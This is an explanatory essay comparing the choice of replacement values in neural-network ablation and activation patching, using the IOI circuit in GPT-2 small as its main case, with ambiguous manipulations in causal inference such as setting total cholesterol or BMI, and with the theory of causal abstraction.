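# Ambiguous manipulations and the choice of ablation values in interpretability

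## What is ablated in a neural network, and what counts as the effect?

An ablation is an experiment that removes the contribution of one part of a trained neural network and measures how the output changes. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses the numbers inside a network to work out which parts carry out which steps of a computation. If a language model can no longer complete a certain kind of sentence after one part is ablated, that part was probably involved in completing such sentences.

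An experimenter who ablates part of a neural network has to replace its output with some number or list of numbers, because later steps of the computation need an input. The replacement could be zero, the part's average output, or its output on a different sentence, and the choice can affect the finding. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data, ran into a similar problem earlier when they asked what it would mean to set a person's total cholesterol to a given level. The same total can come from mixtures of cholesterol types that affect the heart differently.

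### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of a transformer's internal computation that most of the field now uses. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer computes new vectors from the current ones and adds them on. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. These outputs come from attention heads, which carry information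 from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at a single position. The heads in a layer run in parallel. Programmers usually write them as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that the result is exactly the sum of one term per head.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If x_i is the residual stream as it enters layer i, h_i,j the vector that head j adds and m_i the vector that the MLP adds, then

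x_(i+1) = x_i + h_i,1 + … + h_i,12 + m_i.

After the last layer, a rescaling step and a final matrix convert the stream into logits.

Leaving a term out of a sum like this is the same operation as setting it to the zero vector, so even deleting a term means choosing a value for it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value here, and that later parts of the network may rely on the average size of the term.

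Here, a component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can replace: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a single direction in vector space. Its activation is the number or vector it produces for a given input.

### Replacing an activation

To ablate a component, researchers run the network on an input as usual up to that component, overwrite its activation, and then run the rest of the network on the altered stream.

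Activation patching takes the new value from a second run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher repeats this for each component. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a large change suggests that the component's output depends on the landmark. A component that responds only to the text being in English has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out components that depend on the language.

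Heimersheim and Nanda mostly reserve the word "ablation" for overwriting with zeros or averages, and recommend patching as the more controlled alternative. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) instead counts patching as one type of ablation. An advantage of this wider usage is that it treats zero, an average and a value from another run as alternative replacements for the original value.

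Li and Janson (2024) use the following notation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. M(x) is the model's output on input x, and A(x) is the activation of component A on that input. M_A(x, a) is the output on x when the experimenter sets A to the value a and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Setting A to its own activation on x changes nothing, so M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x).

This notation has a direct interpretation in causal inference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the expression do(A = a) for an intervention that sets a variable to a value, as distinct from an observation that the variable has that value. In a network, the sentences on which a head happens to output something close to a will resemble one another in other respects, and any pattern in the model's answers may come from those similarities. If a researcher instead sets the head to a on a fixed sentence,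 the input and the earlier computation stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the intervention. Miller and colleagues write ablation with Pearl's operator, and *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) interprets patching the same way.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make the correspondence exact. They treat a network as a deterministic causal model, in which each variable is a function of others, and define a hard intervention as replacing a variable's function with a constant. They add that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. An experimenter who sets a head to the value *a* therefore knows that the head has that value.

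### From one run to an effect

A single run yields the change on a single input, and researchers want a statement about the component in general. They therefore choose a metric m, a number that they compute from the output (the probability of the right answer, for example), and average the change over many inputs:

effect of ablating A = average over x from D of [ m(M(x)) − m(M_A(x, a)) ].

D is the evaluation distribution, the collection of inputs on which the experimenter tests the model. Besides the metric, the experimenter must choose D and the replacement value a. If a is random or varies from input to input, the average is taken over a as well. Often a comes from a second collection of inputs, the reference distribution, which may differ from D. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes patching in these terms, as a metric averaged over a population of intervention tests.

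A made-up case shows how much the blanks matter. Suppose a component adds 3 to the metric on half of all inputs and 5 on the other half, and interacts with nothing else. Replacing its output with zero lowers the metric by 4 on average. Replacing it with its overall average, 4, lowers the metric by 1 on some inputs and raises it by 1 on the rest, for an average effect of nothing. If the experimenter tests only on inputs where the component adds 5, the two results become 5 and 1. That makes four figures for one component, all correctly calculated. (A different metric would change them again. Li and Janson score the ablated model by how far its predictions depart from the original model's, and with a score like that the ups and downs in this example would not cancel.)

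When the replacement comes from a paired input x′, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) identifies the formula as the natural indirect effect. This is the average outcome on x with the component at its own value, minus the average outcome on x with the component at the value A(x′). The term comes from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

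### The running example: whom John bought flowers for

The best-studied test case is a grammatical task that Wang and colleagues named indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", which appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common places and objects and with names from a list of 100 English first names. Every filler word is a single token, so each position has the same role in every sentence from a template.

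Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The metric suits a network that sums the outputs of its components because, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, each vector added to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, rescaling aside. By contrast, raising a logit by 2 may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component that raises the logits of names in general doesn't affect the logit difference, because it raises "Mary" and "John" alike. However, lowering the wrong name's logit has the same effect on the metric as raising the right name's, so Heimersheim and Nanda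 advise checking the individual logits as well.

Wang and colleagues computed replacement values by averaging over a second set of prompts, the ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, and no single continuation is right. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would blur which names occur, but it would preserve a head's signal that a name is repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one. An average over ABC prompts lacks that signal but keeps whatever the two sets share, such as the grammar of the template and the fact that a name belongs in a certain place. In the original study, then, the evaluation distribution consists of IOI prompts and the reference distribution consists of ABC prompts, which the researchers chose for the information they would remove.

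One can also copy in the opposite direction, running the model on an ABC prompt and inserting activations from the matching IOI prompt to see which ones restore the right answer. Practitioners call this denoising, and the ordinary direction noising. Ablation corresponds to noising, because it removes something from an intact run. If either of two heads is enough for the task, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one repairs the behaviour. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by both methods with ABC prompts, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order.

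### Circuits and faithfulness

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the task. It includes 26 of the network's 144 heads, and its main part follows a simple procedure: find the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate-token heads mark the second "John" as a repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

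To test the proposed circuit, they ablated the output of every head outside it and ran the model on the IOI prompts. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then behaves like the full model. They measured it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the ablated outputs were replaced with averages over ABC prompts.

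Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that the gap is itself an ablation effect, the effect of ablating everything outside the circuit at once. The two things the definition leaves unspecified are therefore unspecified here too, on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues specify their circuit by head and token position, and it includes 1.1% of those pairs. The faithfulness test therefore uses replacement values for about 99% of the head outputs in the network.

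In the same study, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads further along, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. An ablation effect includes the response of every later component, so a small effect can mean either that the ablated component did little or that others compensated for its loss. High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit includes the backups, because a smaller circuit without them, and without some heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after removing the same heads from both.

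GPT-2 small is tiny beside current models, but IOI has remained the common test bed for methods of this kind, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues were still using it in 2026. It has also made differences in procedure easy to see. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier patching studies, on IOI and other tasks, and no two had used the same procedure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that affect results and that researchers often leave unstated. The replacement value alone can be zero, the component's average activation, its activation on a random other input, its activation on a paired input that differs only in the information under study, or a constant found by optimisation.

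## What makes an intervention ambiguous in causal inference?

A researcher can remove a component from a network in several ways, just as a doctor can lower a patient's cholesterol in several ways. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use the cholesterol example to argue that how someone sets a variable often affects the rest of the system. The main modern theories of causation assume that the method makes no difference as long as exactly one variable is set.

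### Two ways to reach the same total

In their hypothetical example, researchers conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets have different results.

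Spirtes and Scheines let HDL and LDL each be either high or low. HDL is high in 20% of the population and LDL in 40%, and the two are independent. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, Medium if exactly one is high, and High if both are high. The table shows the risk of heart disease they give for each combination. Each combination's share of the population is the product of its HDL and LDL shares.

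| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to Medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is 0.1 if the treatment leaves them with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 if it leaves them with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is 0.484 (arithmetic from the table), so the first treatment lowers the risk to about a fifth of the population rate, while the second raises it to about two-thirds above that rate.

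Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable to a value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. Total cholesterol, for example, is a summary of HDL and LDL rather than a further cause of heart disease alongside them, so changing the total means changing at least one of the two.

A survey of people who naturally have Medium cholesterol would find yet another rate of heart disease, (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61. About 73% of these people have high LDL and a risk of 0.8, and the rest have high HDL and a risk of 0.1. The 0.61 is the average of the two risks, weighted by the size of each group. A larger survey would measure it more precisely, but neither treatment produces that risk.

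### Why a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity

Suppose two trials each randomly assign volunteers either to a drug that brings total cholesterol to Medium or to no treatment. One trial's drug works through HDL and the other's through LDL. Randomisation makes the groups in each trial alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them comes from the drug. About 48% of the untreated volunteers have heart disease, compared with 10% of those given the HDL drug and 80% of those given the LDL drug. Both trials are sound, and the researchers in each correctly report that they set total cholesterol to Medium. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in either trial would show that the result depended on how the drug reached that level. They suggest that hidden ambiguity may help to explain why some experiments in psychology and medicine fail to replicate, and why observational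 studies and experiments disagree.

Observational data can contain evidence of ambiguity that is missing from a trial. The example also includes Disease 1, which depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Among people who naturally have Medium cholesterol, 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it (again, calculated figures). The gap arises because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, and an alert researcher would infer from it that "Medium" covers different kinds of people. In a trial of a single drug, everyone reaches Medium in the same way, so the gap disappears.

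The usual assumption that no manipulation is ambiguous can also lead to a false conclusion about Disease 1. Spirtes and Scheines consider algorithms that infer causes from the statistical pattern among Disease 1, total cholesterol, heart disease and another illness that depends on LDL. An algorithm that makes this assumption returns the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. But a drug that changed the total by raising HDL would raise the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations instead returns "can't tell".

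Setting total cholesterol to Medium could have an effect on heart disease of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how Medium is reached. Spirtes and Scheines consider this full range the most informative answer available without further information. A Bayesian could instead put a probability on each way of reaching Medium and report the average, but the result depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. Equal probabilities give 0.45, and the natural proportions give the survey figure of 0.61. Answering "can't tell" is safe but leaves out that only two values are possible. Reporting one possible value, such as 0.1, with no sign that there are others is misleading, and a randomised trial produces this kind of answer.

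### When the ambiguity makes no difference

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the risks of heart disease. The risk is now 0.1 when total cholesterol is Low, 0.3 when it is Medium and 0.8 when it is High. A doctor can still reach Medium in two ways, but the risk is 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high. The survey, the trial and the doctor's treatment now all give the same risks. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate.

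The effect on Disease 1 remains indeterminate, because it is still 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. A manipulation can therefore have a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another, so a researcher has to check each outcome separately.

In the second example, HDL and LDL each act on the heart, and the effect of their total is determinate only because two of the risks happen to be equal. Standard methods for inferring causes from data rule out such coincidences by assuming the Causal Faithfulness Principle, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit. Spirtes and Scheines had to relax this principle to allow for determinate effects at all. The equality would not be a coincidence if the outcome responded to the total itself, as the reading on a kitchen scale depends on the weight of a bag of fruit and not on the mixture of apples and pears.

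An instruction to the doctor to change total cholesterol and leave everything else alone would still be ambiguous, as Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Suppose a third variable records whether two independent switches are in different positions. One can change that variable by flipping the left switch and leaving the right one alone, or by flipping the right and leaving the left alone. A scientist whose description of the system contains only the third variable has no reason to prefer either.

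Drugs raise the same difficulty. One drug might lower LDL and leave HDL alone, while another lowers both by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. A scientist who describes blood by its HDL and LDL levels will say that the second drug changed two things, while one who uses their total and difference will say that it changed only one. Spirtes considers whether some variables are more natural targets of intervention than others. The positions of two separate particles seem to be natural targets, because one can push either particle without touching the other. He doubts that this helps with inflation and GDP, or with personality traits, which do not occupy separate places.

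### The debate over obesity

Epidemiologists have argued for nearly two decades about a real case of this problem, the effect of obesity on mortality. Studies of this effect usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that these studies do not specify which interventions on BMI they compare. Diet and exercise might bring the same person to the same BMI but lead to different chances of dying. Pearl later replied to Hernán and Taubman in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018).

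They described this as a failure of consistency, a condition that connects observed outcomes with those an experiment would produce. Consistency holds if a person who in fact had BMI 25 would have had the same outcome had an experimenter set their BMI to 25. If different ways of setting BMI to 25 lead to different outcomes, there is no single "outcome at BMI 25."

The title question of *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) is too vague to answer. It becomes more precise if one asks about fresh water, then a swig of fresh water, then a swig from the Broad Street pump, the London well that spread cholera in 1854. Hernán recommends adding detail until no meaningful vagueness remains. On his website, he gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that people take for granted but that isn't a good scientific question.

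This advice is hard to apply because it requires deciding which vagueness is meaningful. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* points out that researchers can always find some further variation in an exposure, so arguably nothing that epidemiologists study strictly satisfies consistency. Researchers therefore have to judge which variations matter for their outcome. Some proceed knowing that consistency probably fails. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases in Belgium* estimates the benefits of lower BMI by assuming that every way of lowering it has the same effect on disease, and concedes that this is unlikely to be true.

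### Versions of treatment

Sometimes the person who wants to know a treatment's effect cannot choose how the treatment is carried out. In an example from *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011), a patient may be able to choose surgery but not the surgeon. In their notation, Y_j(a, k) is the outcome person j would have under version k of treatment a. If any one of three surgeons could operate, each patient has three potential outcomes under surgery. If those three are equal for every patient, an analyst can ignore who operates. VanderWeele calls this condition treatment variation irrelevance. Like determinacy, it may hold for one outcome and fail for another.

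When the versions do differ, the ordinary estimate of the effect of surgery still compares the average outcome if everyone had surgery, each from the surgeon they would then have had, with the average outcome if nobody did. The analyst does not need to know who operated on whom. But in an observational study, the analyst has to adjust for anything that influences both whether people have surgery and which surgeon they get, such as their health plan, even if it affects their survival in no other way.

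An estimate of this kind describes the treatment under the current way of assigning versions. VanderWeele and Hernán warn that a treatment can do better than the alternative on average even if some version of the alternative would do better than every version of the treatment if doctors gave it to everyone. This can happen if doctors rarely use that version. The cholesterol example contains a similar reversal. With the natural mixture of HDL and LDL, people with Low cholesterol have a lower risk (0.4) than people with Medium cholesterol (0.61), but the safest combination in the table is Medium cholesterol with high HDL (0.1).

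The same analysis applies when researchers put many values into one category. "At least 30 minutes of exercise a day" covers people who exercise for 30 minutes and people who exercise for 90. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss two hypothetical ways of moving inactive people into this category. One assigns everyone exactly 30 minutes. The other assigns each person a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already exercise for at least 30 minutes. Both put everyone in the category, but their effects on heart disease may differ.

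VanderWeele and Hernán show that if the analyst has adjusted for all confounding, an ordinary comparison between two categories corresponds to assigning people random draws from the values that people in each category naturally have. The 0.61 for Medium cholesterol corresponds to such draws, so it would be different in a population with other proportions of HDL and LDL. Their own example uses data on 229 older adults in Chicago. Those who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored an estimated 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). As a causal effect, 2.44 is the result of an imaginary trial that assigns people random amounts of loneliness from above or below the cut-off. VanderWeele and Hernán acknowledge that nobody could realistically run such a trial.

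### Pearl's reply

Pearl accepts that diet and exercise may affect mortality differently at the same level of obesity, but he denies that this leaves the effect of obesity undefined. On his account, do(obesity = x) refers to an ideal change in which nature sets obesity to x and leaves everything else as it was, including the way the body responds to obesity. The definition does not depend on how the change is brought about. Researchers can also study the effect of reducing obesity through a particular diet, but that is a different quantity.

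The ideal quantity is useful partly because it carries over from one setting to another. Pearl describes researchers who cannot make people stop smoking but can vary cigarette advertising. They still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because it is a stable biological fact, whereas people's susceptibility to advertising varies from place to place. If they found that smoking had no effect on cancer, they would also know that cigarette taxes and anti-smoking lessons in schools could not reduce cancer rates.

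Pearl also argues that Hernán and Taubman's standard would rule out too much. Doctors measure blood pressure because it affects the body, although the consequences of changing it depend on how it is changed. Drivers can sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects the ride, even though the pressure cannot change unless the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it changes too.

Feasibility turned out to matter less than the debate first suggested. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, deny that their approach can study only interventions that are currently feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in an *Authors' Reply* to their critics, agree that nothing in the logic of the approach requires feasibility, but complain that its proponents have never made clear what an intervention is.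 VanderWeele (2018), in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, proposes that an intervention that sets X to x is well defined for a given outcome and population if each individual would have exactly one value of the outcome (or one probability distribution over its values) when X equals x. Setting total cholesterol to Medium fails this test for heart disease in Spirtes and Scheines' first example and passes it in their second.

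Pearl's reply is convincing about side effects. Suppose exercise both reduces a person's weight and strengthens their heart. The stronger heart is an effect of exercise, not of the lower weight, so an account of what weight does should leave it out. But two people with the same BMI can also have different proportions of fat and muscle, and even an ideal change of BMI would have to produce some particular proportion. Pearl avoids this difficulty by assumption. He agrees that BMI is a crude proxy, treats obesity as a list of factors, and supposes that a model can represent their joint effect, which leaves no ambiguity once the list is complete.

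When the variable is a summary and the list is missing, Pearl's own theory gives the same answer as Spirtes and Scheines. He says that instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue", which permit more than one action, lead to a range of effects unless one adds assumptions. Setting total cholesterol to Medium is such an instruction, and its effect could be 0.1 or 0.8. Setting tyre pressure is not ambiguous in this way, because the ride depends on the pressure itself, however the tyre reached it. The disagreement about obesity is therefore partly a factual one about whether the body responds to BMI or to the different things that BMI combines.

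### Fat-handed interventions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out the conditions an intervention on X must meet to show whether X causes Y. The intervention must change X and override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes X but also affects Y by another route, as a thick finger may press two keys at once. For example, a pill that lowers LDL and raises blood pressure is fat-handed if the question is how LDL affects the heart, because a trial of the pill would measure the combined effect of both changes.

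Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, examined the proposal that scientists can identify the working parts of a mechanism by intervening on the whole and seeing which parts change. But nobody can change the behaviour of a whole without changing some of its parts, and the change in the parts is not a later effect of the change in the whole. An intervention on the whole therefore always changes some parts directly, which makes it fat-handed with respect to them.

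Total cholesterol has a similar structure. A drug changes the total by changing HDL or LDL, both of which affect the heart. Under a strict reading of Woodward's original conditions, no drug could count as an intervention on total cholesterol, because it would affect the heart by a route other than the total. Woodward later amended the conditions so that a variable's parts, or the quantities that define it, do not count as a separate route. The drug can then qualify, but the intervention is still ambiguous, because the amended conditions do not determine whether HDL or LDL should change.

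### Values that never occur

An intervention that can be carried out in only one way and has no side effects can still be hard to learn from if its target value never occurs naturally. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) list three conditions for treating an observational study as if it were a randomised experiment. The treatments must correspond to well-defined interventions, and people's chances of receiving each one must depend only on measured characteristics. The third condition, positivity, requires each treatment to have a probability above zero among people with any given combination of those characteristics.

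Their example of 20 fictional heart patients shows why positivity matters. Twelve of the patients are in critical condition, and nine of these twelve receive a transplant. Of the three who do not, two die. To estimate how many of the twelve would have died if none had received a transplant, the analyst applies the death rate of these three to all twelve and gets eight. If all twelve had received transplants, the data would contain no information about how critical patients fare without one, and the analyst could estimate this only by extrapolating from other patients. As *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* notes, positivity is the only one of the three conditions that researchers can check directly against their data.

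In an experiment, researchers may be able to create the missing cases. Spirtes and Scheines explicitly allow manipulations to values that have zero probability in the population. The experimenter then observes a real response to a state that the system never enters by itself.

An intervention can have several possible realisations, act through a side route, or set a value that never occurs, and each of these problems can arise without the others. A drug that brings total cholesterol to Medium, a common level, without side effects is ambiguous unless we specify which kind of cholesterol it changes. A pill that lowers LDL to a common level but also raises blood pressure is fat-handed, even though the LDL level has only one realisation. A total cholesterol of zero also has only one realisation, because neither kind can be negative, and it could conceivably arise naturally without side effects,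 but no living person has it. Setting the level more exactly would not solve any of these problems, so researchers' exact control over a network's activations does not by itself rule out similar problems there.

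## How can setting an activation exactly still be ambiguous?

An experimenter who ablates an attention head in GPT-2 small chooses every one of the 768 numbers that replace its output. This leaves no hidden mixture, unlike when a drug changes total cholesterol. Running the network again on the same sentence with the same replacement gives the same result, so M_A(x, a) has a single value, and do(A = a) looks as well defined as an intervention could be. Geiger and colleagues argue that such precise control lets researchers test claims about a network's structure by the strictest experimental standard.

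This objection is right about any claim that specifies the vector a. "Replacing this head's output with zeros lowers the logit difference by 2" describes one intervention and one result. But researchers usually want to make a broader claim, such as "the model cannot do the task without this head" or "the choice of verb depends on whether the subject is plural". These claims don't specify a vector, so they cover many possible interventions, and the experimenter has carried out only one of them.

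### Many vectors fit one description

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains activation patching with the subjects "The manager" and "The managers", which take the verbs "is" and "are". Suppose for simplicity that a head outputs two numbers, n and p, where n is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and p is 1 for a person and −1 for a thing. Later components make the logit of "are" exceed the logit of "is" by 2n, regardless of p.

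To set the subject to plural, a researcher can copy the head's output from "The managers" (1, 1) or from "The tables" (1, −1). "Are" leads by 2 either way, so in Spirtes and Scheines's terms the manipulation has a determinate effect on the verb. It may still have an indeterminate effect on another outcome, such as whether the model continues with "who" or "which", if that choice depends on p.

"Without this head" is a less definite description than "plural". The table shows how four replacements affect the verb after "The managers", assuming three-quarters of the subjects in the reference distribution are singular.

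| Replacement for the head's output | Value of n | Lead of "are" over "is" | Drop from the original lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average output | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| Output on a singular subject | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Output on another plural subject | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Researchers use all of these replacements to remove a head's contribution. Each one sets the vector exactly, but the head's measured importance ranges from 0 to 4 depending on the replacement.

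*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) allows this freedom in its definition of a high-level intervention, in which do(C = c) means setting the underlying system to some state i for which C(i) = c. For example, the exact timing of every neuron's spikes determines whether a brain has a 30 Hz rhythm, but many different timings can produce one. The freedom is harmless in that framework because its high-level causes group together only states that have the same effect. In the made-up head, (1, 1) and (1, −1) belong in one group because they have the same effect on the verb, but the replacements in the table don't all have the same effect, so they can't be grouped this way.

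A badly chosen grouping of variables can make even the direction of causation depend on how someone intervenes. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. A researcher might describe this system only by the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Raising the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but raising it through X₂ doesn't. Likewise, raising the Y average changes the X average only through Y₂. Someone who could act only on X₁ and Y₁ would therefore conclude that X causes Y, while someone who could act only on X₂ and Y₂ would conclude that Y causes X. The same could happen in a network if a researcher averaged activations from early and late layers.

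### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Here the detailed model is the network, and the simple one is an algorithm with variables such as "the subject is plural". Geiger and colleagues connect the two with a pair of translations. The function τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact summary if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

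τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Suppose two interventions, i₁ and i₂, both make the subject plural, so that ω(i₁) = ω(i₂). The algorithm then ends in the same state for both, so the network's states after i₁ and i₂ must also be the same once τ translates them. Those network states can therefore differ only in details that τ discards.

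This agreement requirement is closely related to Spirtes and Scheines' idea of a determinate manipulation, except that an abstraction needs agreement on every variable in the high-level model, not just one outcome. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call a version of the requirement the abstract invariance condition and give total cholesterol as an example that violates it. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some past diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol lowered heart disease, while others found that raising it increased heart disease. No model with total cholesterol as the only cause can reproduce both results.

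Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. It answers True if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Six of the nine possible first pairs do not match, so as many as six patterns of activation can mean "no match", and the network must give the same answer as the algorithm whichever of them is copied in. The network has 81 possible inputs. Combining each with activations copied from one other run gives 6,561 cases, and copying from two runs gives 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies that the network and the algorithm agree in all these cases.

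Researchers cannot check every case in a language model, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of copying experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This proportion depends on how often each kind of case occurs in the sample, so it can be high even if the network and the algorithm consistently disagree on a few rare realisations.

If the realisations disagree, one remedy is to allow fewer interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) describes an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its energy at the high level. The high-level model fails if interventions on mass are allowed, but is a useful abstraction if they are not. Another remedy is to assign each realisation a probability. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) does this for a climate model in which many detailed wind maps can produce the same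 value of a high-level wind variable.

Xia and Bareinboim also treat a high-level intervention as a distribution over low-level ones. In their example, two insurance companies offer two kinds of cheap plan. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one kind and 10% under the other. The first company sells four times as many of the good cheap plans as the bad ones, and the second does the reverse. If each company keeps its usual mixture, giving everyone a cheap plan leads to a success rate of 74% at the first company and 26% at the second (calculated from their figures). The effect of "a cheap plan" is therefore well defined only relative to a mixture. Similarly, in resample ablation, the reference distribution supplies the mixture.

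### Ablation as a switch

Geiger and colleagues model ablation with three high-level variables: the input X, the output Y and a switch Z. Both X and Z affect Y, which makes Y a collider. When Z is 0, Y is the network's normal output on X. When Z is 1, Y is the degraded output that the researcher associates with the ablation. If the aim is to erase the concept "dog" from a captioning model, the degraded output might be wrong captions for pictures of dogs and normal captions for everything else. The three-variable model is an exact summary if the ablated network behaves this way. For a circuit, Z is 1 when the researcher has cut the connections outside it, and the behaviour that the circuit supposedly produces should then survive.

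This model barely represents the replacement value. The translation τ sets Z to 0 if the ablated component has the activation the current input would naturally produce, and to 1 if it has any other activation. Replacing the activation with zeros, an average or random numbers would therefore normally give Z = 1 in every case. But ω covers only the one ablation the researcher carried out, so the agreement requirement never compares different replacements.

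In the made-up example, replacing the head's output with zeros makes the language model give "is" and "are" equal probability. Replacing it with the output on a singular subject makes "is" more likely than "are". Each result fits a different three-variable model, and the two models specify different degraded behaviour when Z is 1. If a researcher let ω cover both replacements, neither model would be correct. A three-variable model that passed this stricter test would support a general claim about removing the head, at least across the replacements tested.

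The definitions also imply that the equation fails when a replacement equals the natural activation. If a head's output never varies, mean ablation changes nothing, so τ gives Z = 0 even though ω translates the ablation as Z = 1. This failure seems right, because the experimenter hasn't removed anything.

Causal scrubbing comes closer to comparing replacements. This test replaces activations throughout a network with values from randomly chosen inputs. Geiger and colleagues have ω map every intervention this random procedure produces to Z = 1, and they average the results. But all of these replacements come from real inputs, so even if they gave the same result, setting the activations to zero might not.

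### Side routes

Whether an ablation is fat-handed depends on the claim it is meant to support. Overwriting the head's output isn't fat-handed if the claim is about everything the head does, because the change can reach the model's answer only through that output. If the claim is about the plural, setting both n and p to zero is fat-handed, since it also erases whether the subject is a person. Copying the output from "The manager" into a run on "The managers" changes only n.

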